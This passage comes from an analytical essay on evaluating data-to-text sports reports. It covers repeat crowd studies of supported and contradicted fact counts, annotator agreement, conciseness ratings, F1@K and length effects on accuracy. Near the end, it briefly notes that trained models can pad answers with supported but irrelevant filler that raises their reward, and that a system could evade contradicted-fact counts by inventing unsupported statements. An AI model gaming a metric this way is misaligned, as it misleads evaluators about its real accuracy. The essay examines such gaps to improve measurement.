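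In González-Corbelle and colleagues' repeat, the gap between RBF-2020 and Macro grew from 0.40 to 0.67 contradicted facts per sentence, but it was no longer significant because the workers' answers varied so much. Depending on the source, the standard deviation of the answers was 31 to 52 percent of the average for supported facts and 119 to 234 percent for contradicted facts. With that much variation and 60 tasks per source, a difference between two sources must be about 0.9 contradicted facts per sentence to be significant under Tukey's test. The largest difference in the original study was 0.84, so none of the original differences would have been significant with the repeat's variation and number of tasks. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would take about five times as many tasks.

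The gaps between systems were smaller in Watson and Gkatzia's repeat. ED+CC had 0.64 more contradicted facts per sentence than Macro in the original study, but 0.37 more in the repeat.

### Templ as a test of the workers

Templ copies its numbers straight from the table, so its sentences should contain almost no contradicted facts. The original average of 0.08 fits this, but the averages in the repeats were 0.90 and 1.36.

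Some workers may have entered the two made-up fixtures in Templ's closing sentence as incorrect. Even if every worker did, two claims in one sentence out of eight would add only about 0.25 to the average. Most of the other contradicted facts must be workers' mistakes, such as looking in the wrong row or column, or entering a number without checking.

The workers presumably made similar mistakes with the other sources, so the high counts for the human-written reports are weak evidence against the journalists. Subtracting Templ's count from the others doesn't work as a correction, because it would leave Macro with a negative number of contradicted facts in González-Corbelle and colleagues' repeat. Templ's sentences contain more numbers than Macro's, which gives workers more chances to make mistakes.

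Another possible explanation is that workers entered unsupported facts as incorrect. This probably happened to some extent, and it would have raised the count for the human-written reports in particular, because they contain many unsupported facts. But the count also rose for Templ, whose sentences contain few. In González-Corbelle and colleagues' repeat, it rose by 0.82 for Templ and 0.59 for the human-written reports. In Watson and Gkatzia's repeat, the rises were 1.28 for Templ and 1.46 for the human-written reports.

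### How well the workers agreed

The workers in the repeats also agreed less with one another. The table compares the three studies and a small follow-up that Watson and Gkatzia ran with students and colleagues.

| Study | Annotators | Tasks | Tasks per annotator | Failed checks | Alpha, supported | Alpha, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puduppully and Lapata, both sports | 131 | 600 | 4.6 | not reported | 0.44 | 0.42 |
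| González-Corbelle and colleagues | 144 | 300 | 2.1 | 59 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Watson and Gkatzia, crowd workers | 167 | 300 | 1.8 | 121 | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| Watson and Gkatzia, follow-up, both sports | 17 | 40 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

The alphas are not strictly comparable, because the original figures cover baseball as well as basketball, and González-Corbelle and colleagues calculated theirs from the totals for each task. But using only basketball texts should have made a high alpha for supported facts easier to reach, because Templ's sentences contain many more facts than the others' do. Even the original values are far below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

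The alpha of −0.12 is odd, since workers counted more supported facts for Templ, and that alone should push alpha slightly above 0. It could be explained by a few workers doing many tasks and each keeping to their own typical number. Answers to the same task would then differ more than answers picked at random from the whole study, because answers to one task always come from different people, while two random answers may come from the same person.

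### Students and colleagues as annotators

For the follow-up, Watson and Gkatzia asked 17 students and colleagues with AI experience to do the same kind of task without pay. They randomly picked two tasks per source for each sport, and two people did each task. Nobody failed the check, and the alphas of 0.65 and 0.56 were higher than in any of the crowd studies. They conclude that local participants give more robust results.

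Contradicted facts were again rare in basketball, with averages from 0 for RBF-2020 to 0.56 for ED+CC. But the order for supported facts changed. The human-written reports came first with 6.94 per sentence, followed by RBF-2020 (5.50), ED+CC (5.06), Templ (4.13) and Macro (2.63). In all three crowd studies, the human-written reports had come last and Templ had come first.

The sample is too small to show which ranking is right. Each average comes from 16 ratings of eight sentences, taken from two reports. The human-written reports' average of 0.06 contradicted facts comes from a single fact marked by one person. In baseball, ED+CC had 0.25 contradicted facts per sentence and the human-written reports had 0.75, whereas in the original study ED+CC had 0.72 and the human-written reports had 0.14. But the new averages come from only 4 and 12 marks. Watson and Gkatzia warn against using the results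 to judge individual systems. Three of the basketball differences from Macro are significant by Tukey's test, but the test assumes that the ratings are independent, and each source's ratings come from only two reports.

Templ's low count may also be due to how the participants divided the sentences. Someone who counts shots made and shots attempted as one fact will find five facts instead of eight in a typical Templ sentence about a player. An average of 4.13 would fit this way of counting, especially if the sample included a closing sentence with no facts to support.

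The higher alphas are better evidence, because the change from −0.12 to 0.65 is too large to plausibly be chance. They show that people can agree fairly well using this form, but not why agreement was higher, because the participants differed from the crowd workers in education, motivation and pay, and the texts also differed.

### Possible explanations

González-Corbelle and colleagues suspect that the entry requirements, probably strict enough in 2021, no longer kept out poor workers two years later. If each failed check came from a different submission, about 16 percent of submissions failed in their repeat and about 29 percent in Watson and Gkatzia's, which suggests that carelessness was common. Puduppully and Lapata don't report how many failed in 2021, so it isn't clear that the workers had become worse.

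Careless workers who entered believable numbers passed the check and stayed in the results. Their answers would pull the sources' averages together, because an answer that has nothing to do with the sentence is about the same for every source. Watson and Gkatzia's results fit this pattern:

- Templ's lead in supported facts over the average of the other four sources fell from 3.4 to 1.7.
- The gap in contradicted facts between the two worst systems and the other three sources fell from 0.65 to 0.36.

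Both gaps shrank to about half, as they would if about half of the answers were unrelated to the sentences. In González-Corbelle and colleagues' repeat, Templ's lead also fell, to 2.2, but the gap in contradicted facts grew to 0.88. Random answers can't explain that increase. Perhaps these workers also caught real errors in the neural systems' sentences that the 2021 workers had missed.

Practice may also have mattered. The original workers each did more than twice as many tasks as those in the repeats, so they had more time to learn the tables and settle into a consistent way of counting. Low pay is a less likely cause, because pay in both repeats was based on the UK living wage. Watson and Gkatzia suggest that paid workers may still have tried to finish quickly.

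Watson and Gkatzia's participants mentioned being unfamiliar with the sport and unsure what a "fact" was. These problems make the counts depend more on who takes part, but they can't explain the difference between the studies by themselves, because the 2021 workers had the same instructions and didn't have to know basketball either. Confusion about what counts as one fact should affect the supported counts most, since dividing a sentence more finely adds many correct details and few wrong ones, but those counts were stable. Mistakes in checking facts against the table therefore seem a better explanation for the rise in contradicted facts than disagreement about what counts as one fact.

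Researchers could easily have screened workers more strictly by checking their answers on Templ's sentences about players. Every number in these sentences comes from the table, so a worker who enters four contradicted facts for one sentence is almost certainly wrong. This check would have left the workers' answers about the other sources untouched.

### Repeats of other error counts

Careful annotators can also reach very different totals. In *ReproHum #1018-09*, Klubička and Kelleher (2024) repeated part of a 2022 study by Kasner and Dušek, who had counted errors in 600 short restaurant descriptions written by six data-to-text systems. The repeat covered only redundancies, meaning information that a text gives more than once. Kasner and Dušek had counted the errors themselves, without written guidelines. Klubička and Kelleher hired two language technology researchers and gave them a one-line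 definition of redundancy. In both studies, each annotator checked half of the texts.

The repeat study found the same main trend, with the two systems that write a text in a single step repeating themselves far more than the four that work in two or three steps. But the new annotators counted about twice as many redundancies for the single-step systems, 156 instead of 79 for one and 84 instead of 41 for the other. For the other four systems together, they counted 43, compared with 1 in the original study.

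The counts matched less closely for individual texts. At least one of the two studies found a redundancy in 168 texts, but they counted the same number of redundancies in only 37 of those. Klubička and Kelleher report a correlation of 0.76. This appears to be the correlation across individual texts, because the correlation between the totals for the six systems is above 0.99.

Both new annotators counted about twice as many redundancies as the original annotators had in the same texts, so the difference can't be due to one unusually strict person. Klubička and Kelleher think the two studies probably used different criteria. One annotator explained that a second mention of "low price range" counted as two repetitions, one for "low" and one for "price range", but another person could reasonably count one. The definition of a redundancy didn't specify how much text made up one piece of information.

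Results can also change in a repeat that avoids the problem of units. Belz and colleagues describe a repeat in which two people used the internet to check definitions of scientific terms, answering only yes or no to whether each definition contained a factual error. In the original, both people found an error in 16, 33 and 67 percent of the definitions by three systems. In the repeat, the figures were 57, 51 and 54 percent, so the system with the lowest figure in the original had the highest.

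Some human evaluations give much more consistent results when repeated. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report two repeats of a crowdsourced study in which people chose which of two paraphrases better preserved the meaning of a text. Both repeats ranked the four systems in the same order as the original, with very similar scores. Edinburgh Napier University, Watson and Gkatzia's institution, ran one of them, so the laboratory is unlikely to be why Watson and Gkatzia's fact counts differed from the original study's. Choosing between two texts may be easier to repeat than counting facts in a table full of numbers. The platform may also have helped. González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-3*, report that the ReproHum project moved its crowdsourced repeats to a single platform after the 2023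 round, and that their own repeat had to use Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk.

Treating the original as the correct result is also risky. Belz and Thomson describe another study, on the fluency of generated text, in which the scores from two repeats correlated at 0.75 with each other but at only −0.36 and 0.07 with the original. Templ's known accuracy is a reason to trust the original counts of contradicted facts more than the repeated ones. There is no similar reason to prefer the original order of the middle sources for supported facts, which differs from the order in both repeats.

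### What papers report about their human evaluations

Most studies are never repeated, so readers have to judge them by what the papers report. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. All the papers used people to evaluate longer generated texts, such as summaries, stories and dialogue. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 details that someone would need to repeat or interpret an evaluation, and gave credit for even incomplete information.

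They expected most papers to report 15 or 16 of the details. The median was 7, and only five papers reported more than 13.

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| What the annotators evaluated | 98% |
| Number of texts or other items evaluated | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Instructions to annotators | 52% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to ensure annotation quality | 22% |
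| Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval | 10% |
| Removal of poor-quality answers | 6% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The last row concerns power analysis, which estimates how many ratings a study will need to detect a difference of a given size. It would have been useful for the contradicted counts, where the variation among workers mattered more than the gap between systems. The 6 percent for removing poor answers may understate how common the practice is, because some researchers remove answers without reporting it, as Puduppully and Lapata did in 2021.

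Mei and colleagues also had trouble annotating consistently. On yes-or-no questions, their three assistants agreed with the lead authors 81 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51, based on only five papers. Elsewhere in the article, they report 73 percent and 0.54 for what seems to be the same comparison. The exact percentages in the table are therefore uncertain, but an error of a few points wouldn't change the overall conclusion.

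Researchers increasingly test language models that act as judges by comparing them with human ratings. Mei and colleagues saw no clear improvement in reporting among the papers that did this. If the annotators were careless, a model that agreed closely with them would still look like a good judge.

The 2021 paper does well by Mei and colleagues' lenient standard, reporting roughly 11 of the 20 details, including the number of workers, the platform, the entry requirements and the agreement. But it leaves out the form, the payment and the rule for rejecting answers, and the laboratories could repeat the study closely only because Puduppully and Lapata supplied what was missing. Even with these materials, the repeats found 2.6 and 4 times as many contradicted facts as the original.

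## Do texts with more supported facts lose conciseness?

A program can raise its number of supported facts per report by writing more. A report that lists the points and rebounds of every player will contain more supported facts than one that covers only the five who decided the game, as long as its numbers are correct. Counting per sentence doesn't remove this advantage, because a program can also pack more facts into each sentence.

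Counting contradicted facts, by contrast, favors short texts, because a system that writes less has fewer chances to make mistakes. Anyone comparing texts of different lengths therefore has to account for length.

### Supported and contradicted facts per 100 words

Suppose two reports describe the same game. Text A has 200 words and text B has 450.

| Measure | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts | 20 | 36 |
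| Contradicted facts | 2 | 3 |
| Factual precision | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Contradicted facts per 100 words | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Supported facts per 100 words | 10 | 8 |

B has more supported facts, higher precision and fewer contradicted facts per 100 words. A has fewer contradicted facts in total and more supported facts per 100 words. Contradicted facts per 100 words show how often a reader comes across a mistake. Supported facts per 100 words show how quickly the reader learns something, which is closest to what most people mean by conciseness.

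Padding improves a text's error rate, which is a serious flaw in the measure. If someone adds 250 words about the players' fighting spirit to text A, its error rate drops from 1.0 to 0.44 contradicted facts per 100 words, well below B's, although the text has only got worse. Its precision stays at 90.9 percent. Only the number of supported facts per 100 words gets worse, falling from 10 to 4.4, so it should appear next to the error rate. That number isn't enough on its own either, because a bare list of statistics would score higher than any prose.

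Text B has 250 more words than text A, 16 more supported facts and one more contradicted fact. That makes 6.4 supported facts per 100 extra words, compared with 10 per 100 words in text A. If B is an extended version of A, the extension is less dense than the original but slightly more accurate.

### F1@K

Another approach is to decide how many facts are enough. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, introduced a score called F1@K for long answers to questions such as what is known about the Antarctic Treaty. *K* is the number of supported facts that the reader wants. If a text has *S* supported facts and *N* facts that are not supported, then

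precision = *S* ÷ (*S* + *N*)

recall = *S* ÷ *K*, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A text with no supported facts scores 0. The last formula is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of its two parts is low, so a text with three accurate facts can't score well if the reader wanted thirty. Wei and colleagues include in *N* every fact that a web search failed to support, but for texts A and B, *N* includes only contradicted facts.

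| | Recall, *K* = 20 | F1@K, *K* = 20 | Recall, *K* = 30 | F1@K, *K* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1.00 | 0.952 | 0.67 | 0.769 |
| Text B | 1.00 | 0.960 | 1.00 | 0.960 |

The two texts are almost equally good for a reader who wants 20 facts, but B is clearly better for one who wants 30. F1@K limits the reward for extra facts, but it doesn't measure conciseness. Supported facts beyond *K* add nothing to recall and don't lower the score, so a text with ten times as many facts as B and the same precision would also score 0.960. The formula doesn't include word count, so padding has no effect on the score.

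The result depends on *K*, and nobody knows the right value for a basketball report. Wei and colleagues found that the ranking of the models they tested was fairly stable once *K* was large enough. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets *K* to the median number of facts per response, across all the models' responses to questions of the same kind, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses F1@K to evaluate models. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that a target taken from the models' own output is brittle. For example, invented text A has 22 facts and B has 39, so the median is 30.5 and A scores 0.76. If a third system submits a text with 60 facts, the median rises to 39 and A's score drops to 0.66, although A hasn't changed.

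Jafari and colleagues instead build a list of facts that a good answer should include. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, and have a language model rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic. Recall is then the share of the listed facts that the answer covers, and important facts can count for more. Their results show that a model can make many more claims while covering hardly any more of the list. On 200 prompts from the dataset that Wei and colleagues created, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list and covered 44.4 percent of the list, while GPT-4o mini made 5.2 and covered 42.6 percent. Gemini's precision was lower, at 28.6 percent compared with 38.6 percent for GPT-4o mini. Both precisions are low mainly because many claims didn't appear in the retrieved documents.

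For a basketball report, such a list might contain the final score, the top scorers and the game's turning point. A paragraph about the substitutes' rebounds would raise the number of supported facts without covering anything on the list.

### Two definitions of conciseness

None of these measures involves asking readers. The 2021 study and *Tree-of-Text* both asked people to judge conciseness, but defined it differently. Puduppully and Lapata asked whether a report avoided "unnecessary repetition including whole sentences, facts or phrases". *Tree-of-Text* asked annotators to judge how well a report conveyed information in as few words as necessary, without repetition or irrelevant details.

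A 600-word report that mentions every player exactly once is concise by the 2021 definition, but probably not by the one in *Tree-of-Text*. Van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023), in *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*, call the 2021 criterion "repetition" instead, and note that "conciseness" normally implies being brief while still including everything relevant. "Repetition" is the better name, because a reader who sees a low "conciseness" score will assume that the text was too long.

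### How best-worst scaling works

Both studies used best-worst scaling, in which raters don't give marks but pick the best and the worst text from a set. The usual score is

100 × (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

It ranges from −100 for a text that is always the worst to +100 for one that is always the best.

Puduppully and Lapata showed workers two reports at a time, so the preferred report counted as best and the other as worst. Five sources make ten pairs per game. With 20 games per sport and three workers per pair, each source took part in 240 comparisons for each criterion. A score of −36.67, for example, means a source won 76 comparisons and lost 164.

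The scores are relative. They always add up to zero in a paired design, so a source can gain points just because a weaker one joins the comparison. Even if all five sources wrote long-winded reports, one of them would probably have a positive score.

In *Tree-of-Text*, the annotators saw all five reports on a match and picked the best and the worst. By the usual formula, only one source could then score +100. But in badminton, both the human-written reports and those by Chain-of-Thought scored +100 for conciseness, and the five scores add up to −44.44. The researchers must have calculated the scores differently. They may have divided by the number of times annotators picked a source's reports as best or worst, in which case a source picked only once, as best, would score +100. The size of these scores therefore can't be compared with those from 2021.

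### Conciseness in *Tree-of-Text*

| Text | Badminton | Basketball | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Chain-of-Thought | 100.00 | 66.67 | 50.00 |
| Tree-of-Thought | −44.44 | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| Chain-of-Table | −100.00 | −50.00 | −33.33 |
| Tree-of-Text | −100.00 | −77.78 | −66.67 |

Tree-of-Text has the lowest conciseness score in every sport, tied with Chain-of-Table in badminton. The researchers explain that its reports tend to be "longer and more detailed". This fits the badminton results, where the two methods with the most supported facts also have the lowest conciseness scores.

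The pattern is reversed in baseball, where Chain-of-Thought had the most supported facts and the best conciseness score of the four methods, and Tree-of-Text had the fewest supported facts and the worst score. Apart from the tie, the methods rank the same way for conciseness in all three sports, but their order for supported facts changes. Conciseness seems to depend on how each method writes rather than on how many facts the annotators find.

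Length is the most likely cause. The paper gives no average lengths, but it prints three reports on one badminton match. The human-written report has about 130 words, the Chain-of-Table report about 250 and the Tree-of-Text report about 360. Some of the extra length is repetition. The Tree-of-Text report gives the second set's score three times and the tournament's full name twice. Merging paragraphs that the model wrote separately naturally leads to such repetition.

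If these three lengths were typical, the average badminton counts would give the following rates.

| Text | Words | Supported per 100 words | Contradicted per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | about 130 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Chain-of-Table | about 250 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Tree-of-Text | about 360 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

One match is far too little data to establish the rates, but the calculation shows that the system with the most supported facts per report could easily have the fewest per 100 words. Annotators would then be right to find its reports wordy.

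### The template system

The 2021 basketball results look like better evidence that more facts make a text less concise, but only one of the five sources, the template system Templ, shows this pattern. Templ had the most supported facts and a conciseness score of −36.67, the lowest of the five and significantly lower than Macro's 6.67. RBF-2020 also had more supported facts than Macro, but its conciseness score was only slightly lower, at 3.75.

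In baseball, the template system again had the most supported facts, but its conciseness score was +7.5. The neural systems ENT and ED+CC had fewer supported facts and scored much lower on conciseness, at −22.08 and −39.17. Neural systems of that period often repeated themselves, especially in long baseball reports, and the 2021 definition of conciseness penalises repetition rather than the inclusion of more facts.

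The basketball score is odd, because Templ hardly ever states a fact twice. It does repeat a sentence pattern, using six sentences in a row to report that a player scored so many points "to go with" so many rebounds. Workers may have objected to this repetition, since the definition includes repeated phrases.

Templ uses few words for the facts it reports, though few readers would enjoy the result. One of the two Templ reports that Van Miltenburg and colleagues print has about 130 words, while Macro's report on the same game has about 170. At about 54 correct records per report, Templ would fit about 40 into every 100 words.

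### Two repeats of the conciseness ratings

In 2023, laboratories at Tilburg University (van Miltenburg and colleagues) and the University of Illinois Chicago repeated the basketball ratings as part of the ReproHum project. *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning* (Arvan and Parde, 2023) describes the Chicago work. Each laboratory collected 600 judgments of conciseness on the original reports. An asterisk marks a significant difference from Macro in the same study.

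| Source | Puduppully and Lapata | Arvan and Parde | Van Miltenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 30.83 | 5.83 | −1.67 |
| Templ | −36.67* | −5.83 | 43.75* |
| ED+CC | −4.58 | −5.00 | −25.83 |
| RBF-2020 | 3.75 | 0.83 | −14.58 |
| Macro | 6.67 | 4.17 | −1.67 |

In the Tilburg repeat, Templ went from last place to first and won 72 percent of its comparisons. It also came first for grammar and coherence, after coming last for both in the original study. Belz and Thomson, who organised the repeats, could not explain the reversal.

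In Arvan and Parde's repeat, the five sources came in the same order as in the original, but their scores are so close together that none of the differences is significant. If every worker had answered by tossing a coin, the scores would typically have been about 6.5 points away from zero, and all five are closer than that. Krippendorff's alpha over all three criteria was −0.011, so the workers agreed no better than chance. The matching order is some evidence that the answers weren't entirely random, since five sources can be ordered in 120 ways, but it isn't enough to show that any one source is more concise than another.

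Agreement in the Tilburg repeat was also low, with an alpha of 0.203 for conciseness. Puduppully and Lapata reported 0.47, apparently for all criteria and both sports together. Templ's scores in the three studies average 0.4, which is almost zero, so they give no reason to think that its many facts made it less concise.

The workers may have interpreted the question differently. Van Miltenburg and colleagues looked at two games in detail. In one, Macro's report gives the Spurs' shooting percentages three times, yet one of the three workers preferred it to Templ's. In the other, all three workers preferred Templ's report. Van Miltenburg and colleagues saw no obvious repetition in Macro's, though it gives one team's shooting percentages twice. They suggest that the workers liked a short text with only the essential facts. "Conciseness" can mean either brevity or avoiding repeated phrases, and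 only someone judging brevity will favour Templ.

### Excluding raters who disagree

The results may also depend on which workers Puduppully and Lapata allowed to continue. They released the tasks for each criterion in four batches and, after each batch, excluded workers who had given certain answers they considered wrong. They didn't report this in the published paper or keep an exact record, so the ReproHum organisers reconstructed the rules from what the two researchers remembered.

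- **Conciseness.** A worker failed by preferring a very repetitive report by a neural system to the human-written one. Templ's reports were not part of this check. For the repeats, the organisers chose 12 pairs of reports for the check with an automatic score based on word sequences.
- **Coherence.** A worker failed by preferring any of Templ's reports to the human-written one.
- **Grammar.** There was no check.

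Workers who failed could not take part in later batches, but the researchers kept the answers they had already given.

The conciseness check is reasonable, because anyone can see whether a report repeats itself. The coherence check is harder to justify, because it could exclude workers for their opinions rather than their mistakes. For example, a worker might find eight plain sentences easier to follow than a journalist's story.

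Suppose 40 percent of workers prefer Templ's reports to the human-written ones and the other 60 percent don't. Without exclusions, Templ wins 40 percent of these comparisons, for a score of −20. If the researchers instead split the comparisons into four equal batches and, after the first, exclude everyone who prefers Templ, it wins 40 percent of the first batch and none of the other three. That makes 10 percent overall, for a score of −80. The remaining workers agree with one another perfectly, so alpha rises, and the result looks clearer and more reliable even though the reports haven't changed.

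The effect must have been smaller in the real studies. Many workers never saw a check, and in the Tilburg repeat workers did an average of only 4.4 conciseness tasks each. The checks also removed careless workers, since someone who answers at random fails a check half the time. The checks can't explain the reversal, because the Tilburg laboratory used the same coherence check and Templ still came first for coherence, with a score of 25.42.

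Excluding workers may have affected the results more in Chicago. Arvan and Parde ran their repeat after the Tilburg one, and workers excluded by the Tilburg laboratory could not take part. Some workers who favoured Templ were therefore probably missing, even from the conciseness ratings. Their absence would have moved the results towards those of the original study, so the matching order is weaker confirmation than it seems. Neither laboratory reports how many workers it excluded.

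A safer check would use a pair with an indisputable answer, such as a report and a copy with one paragraph repeated. This would catch careless workers without penalising anyone for their taste.

### Do longer texts have a larger share of errors?

Even if readers don't mind the length, extra facts are only useful if they are about as accurate as the rest. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They asked for about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words with an otherwise identical prompt. A program split each text into facts and checked each one against a Wikipedia page and then, if necessary, a Google search. Facts that it could not confirm counted as errors.

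For biographies, precision fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1 percent at 100 words to 96.9 percent at 500. The share of errors in the biographies therefore rose from 5.5 to 9.5 percent between 100 and 500 words. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains more than eight times as many errors as a 100-word one.

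In a test, the program agreed with human annotators on 89 percent of the facts. It disagreed with them more often than it found errors in the biographies, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The trend is more believable, although longer biographies probably contain more obscure details, which the program can fail to find online even when they are true.

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, using only the biographies.

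- **Errors that lead to more errors.** A wrong fact made an error in the next fact slightly more likely, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect vanished after that. The researchers also put a mistake into the opening sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2 percent, compared with 90.8 percent after the original opening.
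- **The amount of text already written.** The model wrote 200 words about a person's career after a section on another topic. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92.5 percent, whether the earlier section had 100 words or more than 400.
- **Running out of reliable facts.** The model wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two. Covering two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 86.0 to 88.3 percent for early life and career.

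They conclude that the model first uses the facts it has learned best and then turns to less certain ones. This is the best of the three explanations, but the evidence is indirect because they could not observe what the model had learned. They also tested only one model, which is now old.

Other studies found more signs that errors build up. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), models had to answer several factual questions in one response. Accuracy fell by about 5 percent with each further question, and errors made later errors more likely. The models couldn't choose the facts they knew best, so these results don't rule out Zhao and colleagues' explanation for biographies.

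Neither task resembles writing from a table, where the model doesn't have to remember the facts. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) is closer, because it examines summaries of long documents. Hallucinations, here meaning content unfaithful to the document, were concentrated towards the end of the summaries, and more so in longer ones. Since the document contains the facts, the model can't have run out of them in the usual sense of having no more to recall.

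A box score has more than enough records to fill 500 words, but far fewer are worth mentioning. Once a model has used those, it may turn to trivial statistics or to remarks that the table can't support. A longer report isn't necessarily less accurate, as text B shows, but its extra facts may be less reliable than the first ones.

### When are more facts better?

More supported facts help readers who would otherwise have to look elsewhere for them. A coach preparing for the next opponent may want every player's statistics, and a longer report is more likely to include the ones the coach needs. A longer report is also useful as an archive record. F1@K with a high *K* is a sensible measure for these uses if precision stays high.

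Someone who just wants to know how a basketball game went needs only a few facts, and the choice of facts matters more than their number. In the basketball results of *Tree-of-Text*, 64 percent of the records extracted from Chain-of-Thought's reports also appeared in the human-written reports, compared with 75 percent of those from Tree-of-Text's. Chain-of-Thought's reports contained more records, so they also included more that a journalist had left out.

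For very simple requests, researchers can measure excess length directly. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) compares each answer with the shortest sufficient answer and counts the extra characters. This works for a question like "Who won?" but not for a match report, because people disagree about what a sufficient report contains.

Fewer facts are also better when an editor has to check each one before publication, or when a single mistake would do serious harm. Text B has higher precision than text A, but an editor would have to check 39 facts instead of 22 and find three errors instead of two.

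Training models to produce many supported facts may also encourage filler, meaning claims that are supported but irrelevant. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several such training methods and found filler in about two fifths of the long responses. One method's reward rose with the amount of filler, although the reward included a term for relevance. A model trained to produce supported facts from a box score could likewise learn to list every substitute's rebounds.

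## Which hallucinations do the two counts miss?

In the 2021 study, Puduppully and Lapata had workers count supported and contradicted facts while "ignoring hallucinations, i.e., unsupported facts". Invented facts that the table doesn't cover therefore change neither count.

Suppose two reports on the Hawks' win each contain ten supported facts. Report C also contains five invented statements: Lee had just recovered from an ankle injury, the Hawks have won three in a row, the crowd gave Lee a standing ovation, his coach called it his best game of the season, and the Hawks play in Boston next. Report D has no invented statements, but it gives Lee 25 points instead of 24.

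| | Supported | Contradicted | Unsupported | Factual precision | Supported share of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report C | 10 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 67% |
| Report D | 10 | 1 | 0 | 91% | 91% |

Report C has the better counts, although a third of its statements have no basis. A system can also improve its score without becoming more accurate. If it often gets shooting percentages wrong, it can write about injuries and upcoming opponents instead, and its contradicted facts will disappear.

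### Inventions in the systems' reports

In basketball, SeqPlan, the system from *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning*, averaged 0.17 contradicted facts per sentence, compared with 0.27 for Macro, but the difference was not significant. An automatic metric found an average of 6.56 wrong names per report for SeqPlan and 4.60 for Macro, a significant difference. The researchers found that most of the wrong names came from incorrect statements about the teams' next games. SeqPlan tries to name both teams' next games, while Macro names only one team's. Workers who followed the instructions ignored these mistakes, as they did the made-up fixtures in Templ's reports.

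Unsupported facts can contradict one another without affecting the counts. In a baseball report, SeqPlan wrote that the St. Louis Cardinals beat the Milwaukee Brewers "to avoid a three-game sweep", which means that the Cardinals had lost the previous two games to the Brewers. In the next paragraph, the Cardinals have won four in a row. Later, the Brewers have lost seven of their last eight games, although the first statement implies that they won the two games before this one. These statements can't all be true, but the data for a single game don't show which ones are false.

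### "Inconsistent with the table"

The annotators in *Tree-of-Text* counted "statements inconsistent with the table" as contradicted facts. This phrase could cover only statements that the table shows to be wrong, or it could also cover facts that are absent from the table. The paper doesn't specify which meaning the annotators should use, and its introduction treats both inaccurate text and absent information as hallucination.

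The choice between the narrow and broad readings can change a count a lot. The human-written report on Akane Yamaguchi's badminton semi-final presents the match as the world champion against the Olympic champion, gives the date of the final, and mentions that her next opponent won the other semi-final in straight games. The tables describe only Yamaguchi's match. These statements add at least three to the contradicted count on the broad reading and none on the narrow one.

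The averages suggest that the annotators mostly used the narrow reading. Human-written baseball reports often include background on earlier games and the standings, yet they averaged only 0.33 contradicted facts. The low average for human-written basketball reports, 0.44, is weaker evidence, because they came from a dataset from which Wang had removed passages that the box score didn't support, cutting the average report from 334 words to 206.

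If the annotators did use the narrow reading, they ignored statements that the system was instructed not to write. The prompt for its paragraphs, which are written by gpt-4o-mini, includes the instruction that a report "cannot describe anything not included in the Tables". An unsupported fact breaks this rule even if it is true. The same fact would be normal background in a journalist's report, so counting it as an error would be fair for the model's reports but not for the journalist's.

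### Opinions presented as facts

Yamaguchi won 42 of the 66 rallies in the semi-final, but the Chain-of-Table and Tree-of-Text reports both call the match "thrilling", and the Chain-of-Table report describes both players as "refusing to give an inch". No column in the table measures how thrilling a match was, so annotators may disagree about whether the word is accurate, as they may with "dominated".

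The Chain-of-Table report also describes the fans as "eagerly anticipating their next showdown". This goes further than calling the match thrilling, because the model had no information about the fans. The human-written report contains plenty of opinion too, such as "breathtaking badminton", but its writer may have watched the match. A reader can't tell which report's opinions might come from watching it.

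Opinions like these are common in the reports that older systems were trained on. Wang classified 157 unsupported passages in human-written basketball reports, and 23 of them were judgments, such as the claim that a player had carried the team to victory.

### True statements missing from the table

Treating every unsupported fact as an error creates the opposite problem. If the Hawks really have won three in a row, a reader may be glad to know it. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured how much the treatment of such additions affects results. They studied short answers to general knowledge questions, with a reference answer for each question in place of a table.

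They compared two definitions of hallucination. Under reference faithfulness, an answer contains a hallucination if the reference doesn't support one or more of its claims. Under factual correctness, it contains one if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim, such as a name or date, is false. The count of contradicted facts uses a third, more lenient rule, as these examples from their annotation guide show.

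| Question | Reference | Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness | Contradicted facts |
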